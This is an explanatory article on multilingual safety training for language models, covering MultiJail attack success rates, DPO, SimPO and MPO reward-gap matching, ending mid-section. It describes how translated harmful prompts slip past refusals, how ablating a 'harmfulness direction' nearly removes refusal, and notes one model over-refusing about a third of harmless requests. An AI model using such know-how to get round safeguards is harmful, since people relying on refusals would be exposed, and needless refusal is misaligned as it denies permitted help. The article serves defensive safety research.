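# Preference optimization that anchors non-English safety margins to English behavior

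## Why models refuse less in other languages, and how preference training works

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse requests for help with serious harm such as fraud or building weapons. Most of the examples in that training are in English, and refusals carry over only partly to other languages. A model may decline a request in English and then answer the same request in Korean. One family of training methods tries to close this gap by using the model's own English behavior as an anchor and moving its behavior in each target language toward it. The main examples are reward-gap matching (MPO, 2025) and language-imbalance-driven rewarding (LIDR, 2024). Both build on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

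*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful questions in English and other languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, failed to give a meaningful refusal to 14.6% of the questions in English, 52.4% in Korean and 49.5% in Bengali. This share is called the attack success rate (ASR). With 315 questions, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by five or six points, so the gap between English and Korean is far too large to be chance, but the difference between Korean and Bengali could be.

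ASR does not closely follow the amount of text available in a language. Llama's ASR was 16.8% in Arabic, close to its rate in English. It was 37.8% in Swahili, a low-resource language (one with little text in the training data), but higher still in Korean. Google's Gemma-2-9B was safer in every language, but its ASR also rose, from 2.5% in English to 20.3% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues note that the models' developers consider the tested non-English languages unsupported and advise further safety work before deploying the models in them.

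### The gap in current models

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones vary a great deal. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) produced versions of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in 60 languages and of 500 from WildGuardMix in 44. Both collections are in English. The table gives the percentage of requests that six open models answered with unsafe content.

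| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Olmo's failure rate on HarmBench is zero in English but 13.7% in the translated versions. Llama-3.3 fails most often in English, which is awkward for any method that uses English as its standard. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS have almost no gap between languages, although this is partly because GPT-OSS refuses a lot, including about 32% of harmless requests built to resemble the harmful HarmBench ones. The translated versions also vary the harmful term in each request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but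 that variation alone probably doesn't explain Olmo's increase.

An average over dozens of languages can also hide very low refusal rates in some of them. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and tested the three models that Zhao and colleagues used: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven mid-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages, which include Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Qwen's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6% in the high-resource group to 28.8% in the low-resource group. Refusal of harmless prompts stayed low, averaging 9.8% in the low-resource group.

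Published evidence suggests that the strongest closed models refuse only slightly less in other languages than in English, at least in widely used languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored 14 models from 0 (full compliance with harmful prompts) to 1 (refusal), first on English prompts alone and then on a pool that added Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both times because the providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so those scores don't measure the models themselves. Among the other twelve, the average drop was about 0.03 and the largest was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These numbers slightly understate the difference between English and the other languages because the pool also contains the English prompts.

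The AI company Anthropic put harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Results were similar across the seven languages, with English having the lowest rate of harmless responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same languages. Neither Anthropic's tests nor Naphade's include Swahili, Bengali or any of the six languages in which Aziz and colleagues found that refusal collapsed.

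### Why developers cannot simply train in every language

The most direct remedy is to train on safety data collected in each language, but little of that data exists. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and found 118 English-only safety papers in 2024, compared with 35 that covered any other language. Of 24 highly ranked chatbots whose makers had published a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and testing in several languages.

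Neuwinger and colleagues give practical reasons for the shortage. Recruiting native speakers to write and judge harmful material is slow and expensive, and existing human testing rarely covers low-resource languages at scale. A language model could write or translate the data, but a well-trained model often refuses because the material is harmful by design.

That leaves ordinary machine translation of English data, which is cheap and available for many languages. Translations into low-resource languages often contain odd phrasing and errors, and Zhao and colleagues argue that preference training is especially sensitive to such noise. If translation turns a harmful question into a harmless or meaningless one, the refusal labeled as the better answer becomes the wrong one. If the refusal itself is garbled, training makes the model more likely to produce garbled text. Machine translation into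 English has long been used to check content, but an error there affects only one decision and isn't trained into the model.

Filtering translated examples for quality helps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered translations matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. But Hindi has much more text online than Swahili, and filtering works only if the translation system produces enough good translations to keep.

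### Preference pairs and log-probability

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the "winner") and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (the "loser"). In safety training, the preferred answer is the safe one, usually a refusal, and the dispreferred answer is the unsafe one.

Training on such pairs needs a number for how strongly the model leans toward each answer, and the model's own probabilities supply it. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because such products become extremely small, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

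$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before the $i$-th. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. Log-probabilities are never positive, and more probable answers have log-probabilities closer to zero.

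Many methods also use a reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Comparing the trained model with this copy shows how far training has moved the model on a given answer. A penalty on that movement keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

### Direct preference optimization

The older way to train on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to the reference model. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the separate reward model. Their starting point was that the second stage has a known best solution, and that one can solve its formula for the reward:

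$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\right] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Subtracting one log from another gives the log of a ratio, so an answer's reward is a constant $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This is called an implicit reward because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities. $\beta$ sets how heavily the method penalizes distance from the reference model. The prompt-only term, which contains $Z(x)$, is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

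DPO then borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that the first of two options wins depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of zero gives a chance of one half, and a large positive difference gives a chance near one. The function that does this conversion is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Write $\rho_w$ for the preferred answer's log-ratio, which is the whole answer's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ for the dispreferred answer's. The DPO loss is the negative log of the chance that the preferred answer wins, averaged over all the pairs (the $\mathbb{E}$ stands for this average):

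$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\right]$$

Training lowers this loss by making the safe answer more probable relative to the unsafe one than it was in the reference model.

Two features of the formula matter when comparing languages. First, DPO's reward measures how much the model has changed since the start of training, not how safe it was to begin with. At the first training step the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has the same loss of about 0.69, whether it is a Swahili pair on which the model is badly unsafe or an English pair on which it is already safe. Second, the formula adds up log-probabilities over whole answers, so a small shift in each token of a 200-token answer counts ten times as much as the same shift in each token of a 20-token refusal.

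### SimPO and its fixed margin

In 2024 Meng and colleagues proposed simple preference optimization (SimPO), which drops the reference model and divides by length. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, again multiplied by a constant:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a harmful answer has 200 tokens with an average of −0.9. The totals are −20 and −180, so the refusal looks far more probable, mostly because it is shorter. Dividing each total by its number of tokens puts the harmful answer slightly ahead. Zhao and colleagues observe that refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long, which makes this correction particularly relevant to safety data.

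Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the average log-probability per token of the preferred and the dispreferred answer. The loss has the same shape as DPO's, with one addition:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l) - \gamma\big)\right]$$

The new term $\gamma$ is a fixed margin, a positive number that the developer picks before training. The loss for a pair falls below 0.69 only when the safe answer's lead exceeds $\gamma$, so a slight lead is no longer enough. As the lead grows further, the loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so training pushes less and less to widen the lead but never stops. The same $\gamma$ applies to every pair, whatever the language and however clear-cut the question.

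The English-anchored methods change different parts of preference training. Reward-gap matching keeps the per-token average and takes its target from the English version of the same pair, while LIDR changes where the pairs come from. One reason to try something new is that plain DPO on machine-translated pairs gave Zhao and colleagues uneven results. Llama's ASR on MultiJail fell from 20.3% to 3.2% in Chinese but only from 37.8% to 37.1% in Swahili. Noisy translation could explain the small drop in Swahili, or the model's Swahili may have been too weak to learn much from so few examples. These figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

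### The training set, the test sets and the scoring

The few examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of English preference pairs about safety. Zhao and colleagues sampled 100 of its harmful prompts and had the model being trained write a refusal to each. They used the refusal as the preferred answer and the collection's existing answer as the dispreferred one. They translated the prompts and answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili with Google Translate, which gave them 700 pairs including the English originals.

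They tested the results on three sets of harmful prompts. Native speakers translated MultiJail's 315 English questions by hand into nine languages, so errors in its wording should be rare. AdvBench-X consists of roughly 500 harmful English instructions and their translations into other languages. Each CSRT prompt mixes several languages, up to ten, to test whether a model still recognizes a harmful question when no one language dominates.

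Scoring for all three follows the MultiJail procedure. OpenAI's GPT-4o translates each answer into English, then classifies it as safe (a meaningful refusal), unsafe, or irrelevant (unrelated to the question). Unsafe and irrelevant answers both count as successful attacks, and the ASR is their combined share of all answers.

The procedure relies heavily on GPT-4o, which serves as both translator and judge. Zhao and colleagues defend the choice by citing OpenAI's documentation of the model's support for Swahili and Bengali. Aziz and colleagues provide some independent evidence on a closely related model, the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They had people check 600 of its verdicts, and the people agreed with 92.5% of them. When GPT-4o-mini was wrong, it more often labeled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse, which would make the model being tested look safer than it is.

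Counting irrelevant answers as successful attacks prevents a model from earning a good score by producing nonsense, but it also makes the ASR partly a measure of language skill. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models in Somali and found that most answers from three of them were off-topic, incoherent or in an unrelated language. It concludes that the gap with English reflects missing refusals and should not be read as a rate of harmful help. *Minionese* (2026), another multilingual safety benchmark, uses scoring similar to MultiJail's and counts any answer the judge does not recognize as a refusal as a successful attack. Neuwinger and colleagues count only answers that comply with the harmful request, so their percentages are lower for the same behavior and should not be compared directly with MultiJail's. When a method lowers the ASR in Swahili under the MultiJail rules, the model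 may be giving fewer harmful answers, fewer incoherent ones, or both.

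## The safety margin and what it measures

To train a model's Swahili toward its English, a developer needs a number for how strongly the model favors a safe answer over an unsafe one in each language. The general name for this quantity is the safety margin. Zhao and colleagues use a version called the reward gap. For a prompt $x^t$ in language $t$, with safe answer $y_w^t$ and unsafe answer $y_l^t$, it is

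$$\mathrm{RG}^t = s_\theta(y_w^t \mid x^t) - s_\theta(y_l^t \mid x^t)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is an answer's average log-probability per token, which is SimPO's reward without the constant $\beta$. The developer feeds the model two finished answers and reads off the probability it gives to each token, so the model doesn't generate any text during this calculation.

The numbers below are invented. They describe a harmful English prompt with two answers, a refusal and an unsafe one, and the Swahili translations of both answers.

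| Answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English refusal | 20 | −16 | −0.80 |
| English unsafe answer | 150 | −330 | −2.20 |
| Swahili refusal | 40 | −60 | −1.50 |
| Swahili unsafe answer | 320 | −496 | −1.55 |

The English reward gap is −0.80 − (−2.20) = 1.40, and the Swahili gap is −1.50 − (−1.55) = 0.05. Because these are logarithms, a gap of 1.40 means a typical token of the refusal is about four times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe answer. In Swahili the ratio is only 1.05, so typical tokens of the two texts are about equally probable.

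Without the division by length, the comparison between languages would be reversed. The refusal's total exceeds the unsafe answer's by 314 in English and by 436 in Swahili. The gap is larger in Swahili mostly because the unsafe Swahili answer has so many tokens.

### The measurement behind MPO

Zhao and colleagues computed the average reward gap for three models on 100 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. They also gave each model the same 100 prompts and recorded the attack success rate (ASR).

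| Language | Llama-3.1 gap | Llama-3.1 ASR | Gemma-2 gap | Gemma-2 ASR | Qwen2.5 gap | Qwen2.5 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

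Within each model, larger gaps mostly go with lower ASRs. Ranking Gemma's languages from largest to smallest gap gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest ASR. For Llama and Qwen, the two rankings differ only by swaps between adjacent languages. These results seem to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the gap reflects a model's safety in a language "to some extent".

Six languages is a small sample, though, and the languages differ in more than safety. A model usually follows instructions less well in a language it has seen little text in, and Google Translate may also produce worse sentences in that language. Either problem could both lower the gap and raise the ASR, even if the gap had no direct connection to refusal.

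The English figures may also be inflated. Llama's 1.58 is exactly the average English gap that Zhao and colleagues give for their training pairs, so the measurement probably used those pairs, in which the model itself wrote the English refusals. Models tend to give high probability to their own sentences. The refusals in the other languages came from Google Translate, so part of the drop outside English could come from the difference in who wrote them. This can't explain the whole drop, because Qwen's gap with translated Chinese refusals is nearly as large as its English gap.

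### The DPO-style gap

One can also compute a gap from DPO's implicit reward, which compares the whole answer's log-probability under the model with its log-probability under a reference model. Zhao and colleagues used each model's base version as the reference. This version has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

Suppose the base model's totals for the four invented answers are −40, −340, −90 and −512, in the order of the table. Suppose also that later training raised the total for the English refusal by 24 and for the unsafe English answer by 10, which gives a DPO-style gap of 14 (with $\beta$ set to 1). If it raised the Swahili refusal by 30 and the unsafe Swahili answer by 16, the Swahili gap is also 14, even though the reward gaps are 1.40 for English and 0.05 for Swahili.

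On the 100 real pairs, the DPO-style gap did not track ASR. Llama's gap was 27.0 in English and 32.2 in Bengali, even though its ASR was six times as high in Bengali. Qwen's largest gap, 23.8, was in Swahili, where it failed on 98 of the 100 prompts. Gemma's gap was, as hoped, by far the largest in English (214.6), but it was also larger in Swahili (96.6) than in Arabic (88.5), despite an ASR of 26% in Swahili and 4% in Arabic.

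Zhao and colleagues give three explanations:

- When a model writes, it uses only its own current probabilities. A score relative to the base model therefore need not match what it does.
- The base model is the wrong reference. The right one would be the checkpoint from just before preference training, which the developers have not released.
- Without a division by length, the greater length of unsafe answers distorts the gap.

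Their comparison doesn't show which of these matters most, because the two gaps differ in both the reference model and the treatment of length. Testing a summed gap without a reference model, or a per-token gap with one, would help separate them. A training experiment gives the length explanation some support. Llama's average ASR on MultiJail fell from 31.9% before training to 6.0% after MPO, but rose to 45.1% when the division by length was removed from MPO's loss.

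### Where the reward gap and ASR disagree

The reward gap also has exceptions. Llama's gaps in Chinese and Korean are close, at 0.36 and 0.29, yet it failed on 22 of the Chinese prompts and 50 of the Korean ones. Even with only 100 prompts per language, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Korean also has nearly the same ASR as Bengali and Swahili, although its gap is about six times as large. On MultiJail, Llama did worse in Korean than in Swahili, the opposite of what the gaps would predict.

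Similar gaps can also correspond to different attack success rates in different models. In Arabic, Gemma and Qwen have almost identical gaps, 0.76 and 0.78, but their attack success rates are 4% and 20%.

Qwen's gap is larger in Swahili than in Bengali (0.20 against 0.14), yet its ASR is 98% in Swahili and 69% in Bengali. The problem may lie with the ASR, since Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen often produces text unrelated to the prompt in these two languages, which raises its ASR. On MT-Bench, which scores instruction following from 1 to 10, Qwen got 7.8 in English, 4.5 in Bengali and 2.4 in Swahili. A model this weak in Swahili might predict a refusal slightly more easily than a harmful answer and still be unable to write either coherently.

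Every gap in the table is positive, even in languages where the model fails on most prompts, so zero is not the boundary between refusing and complying. Averaging may partly explain this, since the mean can be positive even when many individual pairs have negative gaps. The share of negative pairs would be closer to what the ASR measures. But a pair can also have a positive gap when the model usually complies, because of how models write.

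### From fixed texts to what a model writes

The reward gap compares the scores of two existing texts, while the ASR depends on the answer the model writes. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sorry" 30% of the time and "Here" 70% of the time, and that this first word determines whether it refuses. Refusals are formulaic, so the other 19 tokens of a 20-token refusal might each have a log-probability of about −0.1. Harmful answers can be worded in many ways, so the other 149 tokens of a particular 150-token answer might average −1.0. The per-token averages are then about −0.16 for the refusal and −1.00 for the harmful answer. This gives a reward gap of 0.84 in favor of refusing, even though the model complies 70% of the time.

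The first word determines the outcome in this example, but it makes up only a twentieth of the refusal's average and less than a hundredth of the harmful answer's. The calculation also covers only the harmful answer in the data set, and a model may give that answer a low probability but another harmful answer a high one.

There is little direct evidence on how well such scores predict refusal. The closest comes from *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026), which concerns ability rather than safety. The study used models that shared a network design and training documents but differed in their tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. There were 85 tokenizers in all. For four benchmarks, the study compared each model's score with the probability the model gave to the benchmark's text, including any reference answers.

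Probability and test scores were only weakly related. The probability measure was calculated per byte of text and was lower for more probable text, so a useful measure would show a strong negative correlation with the scores. The correlation was −0.30 for a set of math problems, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and 0.02 for a test of grammar. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

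Schaeffer and Koyejo trace the weak relationship to what determines the probability of a correct answer. On a multiple-choice question, that probability depends on whether the model responds with a listed option, which option it picks, and how it spells that option out. The score depends only on which option it picks. Across 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected whether the model responded with a listed option, which doesn't change the score.

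Something similar probably happens with refusals. The probability of a particular refusal depends on whether the model would refuse and on whether it would use those words. If the refusal is a stilted machine translation, the wording could affect its probability more than the decision to refuse does. Subtracting the unsafe answer's average removes this effect only if both answers are worded equally unnaturally.

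Some evidence also supports using fixed texts. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite earlier work in which the probability of reference solutions tracked success rates as pretraining grew. Such scores may therefore be more trustworthy for comparisons that keep the texts and tokenizer the same, such as a model's Swahili before and after training, than for comparisons between its Swahili and its English.

### Whether tokens are comparable across languages

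Tokenizers often keep common English words whole but split words from less common languages into several pieces. Many of those pieces are easy to predict because they only complete a word or character that has begun. An average over tokens can therefore make the model look better at the language than it is.

*Apples to Apples* (2026) examined this problem by testing 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, on translations of the same sentences. The average loss per token (the negative of the average log-probability) had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens, so models appeared better when their tokenizers split the text into more tokens. For the loss summed over whole sentences, the correlation was −0.19, which is not significantly different from zero.

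Larger multilingual models had the same problem. One of them, BLOOM, was trained on little Russian, yet Russian had the best per-token average of the four languages tested. The pattern also held for versions of Llama and Qwen.

The reward gap is the difference between two per-token averages in the same language, and the subtraction removes some of this distortion. Schaeffer and Koyejo propose a simple check for such measures, which is that models that have learned nothing should score the same, whatever their tokenizers. The reward gap passes because an untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the two averages are the same and the gap is zero. But this also makes a gap near zero ambiguous. Llama's gap of 0.04 in Bengali could mean that the model has little preference for refusing, or that it has learned too little Bengali to distinguish the two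 answers.

In a trained model, the size of the gap still depends on the number of tokens. Suppose both answers take three times as many tokens in Swahili as in English, and the model gives each complete answer the same total probability as its English version. The hypothetical English gap of 1.40 would then shrink to 0.47 in Swahili. To match the English gap per token, the Swahili answers would need three times the English difference in total log-probability.

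This bias inflates the correlation with ASR, because the languages that tokenizers split into more tokens are often the ones in which models are less safe. It cannot explain the largest differences. Llama's English gap is about 32 times its Swahili gap, and token counts could not plausibly differ that much. Tokenization could explain much of the smaller differences among Arabic, Chinese and Korean.

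*Apples to Apples* recommends summing log-probabilities over texts with the same meaning instead of averaging over tokens, but for the reward gap, summing would bring back the length problem. Zhao and colleagues divide by each language's own token counts. A possible compromise is to divide by the token counts of the English originals in every language. This would raise the invented Swahili gap from 0.05 to 0.31, still far below the English 1.40. Some earlier studies of how well models predict different languages did something similar with English character counts.

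The number of texts also matters. In *Apples to Apples*, comparisons between English and German were unstable with 100 or fewer sentences and stabilized at around 500. The measurement behind MPO used 100 pairs per language. The two sample sizes are not directly comparable because complete answers are longer than single sentences, but small differences such as 0.36 versus 0.29 deserve little weight.

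### The spatial margin

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses a different kind of safety margin, based on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads a prompt, and each list can serve as a point in space. The spatial margin is how far harmful prompts lie from the region that harmless prompts occupy. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages lie much closer to that region than English ones do, and the shortfall relative to English correlates strongly with ASR.

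The paper's training method, SMO, aims to close that shortfall. Like reward-gap matching, it takes its target for each example from English. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, SMO brought ASR in low-resource languages close to zero, and often to zero, while general multilingual performance remained strong. The spatial margin depends only on prompts, so the length and wording of a refusal don't affect it. But a model that refused everything would also have an ASR of zero, so refusal rates on harmless prompts in the same languages are an important check on this result.

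The paper attributes the safety failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues reached a different diagnosis with the same two models and Gemma-2-9B. They averaged each model's activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, and took the difference between the averages as a "harmfulness direction". A prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activations point in that direction. The direction both predicts and affects behavior. When they removed it from the middle layers, refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

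The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores and were less likely to reach the range in which the model refuses.

The two diagnoses are more similar than they look, because the distance between harmful and harmless prompts can shrink while their ordering stays the same. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 and harmless ones 2 in English, while the Swahili scores are 5 and 1, and the model refuses above 7. The distance, which a spatial margin measures, is half as large in Swahili. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but the model refuses none of the harmful Swahili prompts because they score below 7.

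Aziz and colleagues also showed that the information can be used without retraining the model. They fitted a small classifier to the activations and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. While the model wrote, they added the direction for prompts that the classifier labeled harmful and removed it for the rest. The difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 34 points to 54.5. The model still did not refuse some harmful prompts after the addition, so a low score does not explain every failure.

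*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) comes closer to the view behind SMO. It found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns associated with safety in English, whether the prompts are literal translations or adapted to the local culture, though it describes this evidence as correlational. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing only with English. In Qwen and Gemma, removing a direction that Aziz and colleagues built by pooling ten languages reduced refusal more than removing one built from English alone. An English-only comparison could therefore miss some of what a model has learned about harmful requests in Swahili.

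## The reward-gap matching objective, step by step

MPO measures the reward gap and also uses it as a training target. For each harmful prompt, training moves the model's gap in Swahili, Korean or another target language toward the gap the same model had in English before training.

### The training pairs

Zhao and colleagues replaced the preferred PKU-SafeRLHF answer in each of the 700 training pairs with the model's own English refusal or a translation of it, so that the training text would match what the model produces. Llama, Gemma and Qwen therefore trained on different refusals.

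This match exists only in the 100 English pairs. The other 600 contain machine-translated refusals that the model might never have written itself.

It is unclear what happened when a model did not refuse in English. Llama failed on 9 of 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in English, and Qwen failed on 13. Such prompts matter because when a model barely prefers the refusal in English, the target for its other languages is low.

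### The target and the loss

The target is the reward gap of the English pair, which Zhao and colleagues compute with the frozen reference model:

$$\mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}} = s_{\text{ref}}(y_w^{\text{en}} \mid x^{\text{en}}) - s_{\text{ref}}(y_l^{\text{en}} \mid x^{\text{en}})$$

Here $s_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer's average log-probability per token under the reference model. That model never changes, so the targets are fixed. A developer could compute all 100 once, before training starts, and use each one for the six translations of its pair. Llama's targets average 1.58 but vary between pairs, so a request that Llama firmly rejects in English has a higher target than a borderline one.

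Zhao and colleagues also tried computing the English gap from the model being trained, which worked less well on all three models. In that version both gaps change during training, so the model can match them by weakening its English preference for refusing.

The loss compares the target with the gap in target language $t$, which comes from the model in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\, \mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}\right)^2\right]$$

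The loss for a pair is zero when $\mathrm{RG}^t = \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}} / \beta$. In DPO, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Here it also sets the target gap, which is smaller when $\beta$ is larger.

### The retention term and the training settings

Training on six other languages could damage the English behavior that the method relies on. MPO therefore adds a retention term:

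$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert h^{\text{en}} - h_{\text{ref}}^{\text{en}} \right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h^{\text{en}}$ is the model's hidden state at the last token of an English prompt, and $h_{\text{ref}}^{\text{en}}$ is the reference model's hidden state at the same token. The term is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Zhao and colleagues constrained hidden states instead of output probabilities because earlier work had found that changing hidden states controlled behavior more effectively.

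The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2$, with no coefficient to balance the two parts. The strength of the retention term therefore depends on the size of a model's internal values, which can differ a lot between models. The term has no effect at the first update, because the two lists are identical until training moves the English states.

The English training prompts are all harmful requests, so the term does not directly protect the model's responses to harmless English prompts or to prompts in other languages. Even so, removing it lowered the quality of Llama's ordinary answers, mostly outside English. The term also doesn't keep English behavior fixed, since Llama's English ASR on MultiJail fell from 14.6% to 2.2%.

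Zhao and colleagues trained on the data twice in batches of eight, for a total of only about 175 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked at 0.0000006 for Llama and Qwen and 0.0000004 for Gemma. They tried $\beta$ values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and chose 1.0 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen and Gemma.

Training makes so few small updates that the model may not reach the lowest loss. Zhao and colleagues report that MPO widened Llama's reward gaps more than DPO did in every language, and brought the gaps in languages such as Swahili and Bengali closer to the English gap.

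### A worked example

Llama's average gaps before training were 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. For a single pair with these gaps and $\beta$ at 1.0, the difference inside the square is 0.05 − 1.58 = −1.53 and the loss is about 2.34. Training widens the Swahili gap because it is smaller than the English one.

If later updates raise the Swahili gap to 2.0, the difference becomes 2.0 − 1.58 = +0.42 and the loss is about 0.18. Training then narrows the gap, and stops adjusting it only when it equals 1.58.

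With $\beta$ at 1.5, the Swahili gap settles at about 1.05, where 1.5 times that gap equals the English gap of 1.58. The loss used for Gemma and Qwen is therefore minimized when the other language's gap is two-thirds of the anchor language's gap, not when the two are equal. Gemma's average English gap was 2.32, so its other languages would settle around 1.55.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and a model can reach the same difference in several ways. In the invented Swahili example from the previous section, the refusal averaged −1.50 per token and the unsafe answer −1.55. Raising the refusal to −0.80 and lowering the unsafe answer to −2.38 gives a gap of 1.58. Lowering them to −2.50 and −4.08, respectively, gives the same gap and therefore the same loss, but makes the refusal less probable than before. The probability that both answers lose has to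 go to other answers, some of which may be harmful too.

### The gradient

The gradient shows how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Write $z$ for the difference inside the square:

$$z = \beta\, \mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}$$

The loss for one pair is $z^2$, and by the chain rule its gradient is $2z$ times the gradient of $z$. The English gap is a constant, so only the target-language gap contributes:

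$$\nabla_\theta z^2 = 2z\, \nabla_\theta z = 2\beta\left(\beta\, \mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}\right) \nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^t$$

The last factor follows from the definition of the gap, where $s_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token under the model in training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^t = \nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y_w^t \mid x^t) - \nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y_l^t \mid x^t)$$

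Moving the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^t$ makes the refusal more probable relative to the unsafe answer. The factor multiplying this gradient sets the strength and direction of the update. In the worked example with $\beta$ at 1.0, the factor is 2 × (−1.53) = −3.06. Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, so a negative factor widens the gap. If the Swahili gap were 2.0, the factor would be +0.84 and the update would narrow the gap.

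A pair further below its target gets a stronger push. Llama's average gap in Arabic was 0.60, which gives a factor of −1.96. So the typical Swahili pair starts with a push about one and a half times as strong as the typical Arabic pair's. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that in DPO every pair starts with the same weight.

The division by length inside $s_\theta$ also gives each token in a shorter response more weight. In the invented example, the Swahili refusal has 40 tokens and the unsafe answer has 320, so each token of the refusal carries eight times as much weight as each token of the unsafe answer.

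### What happens above the target

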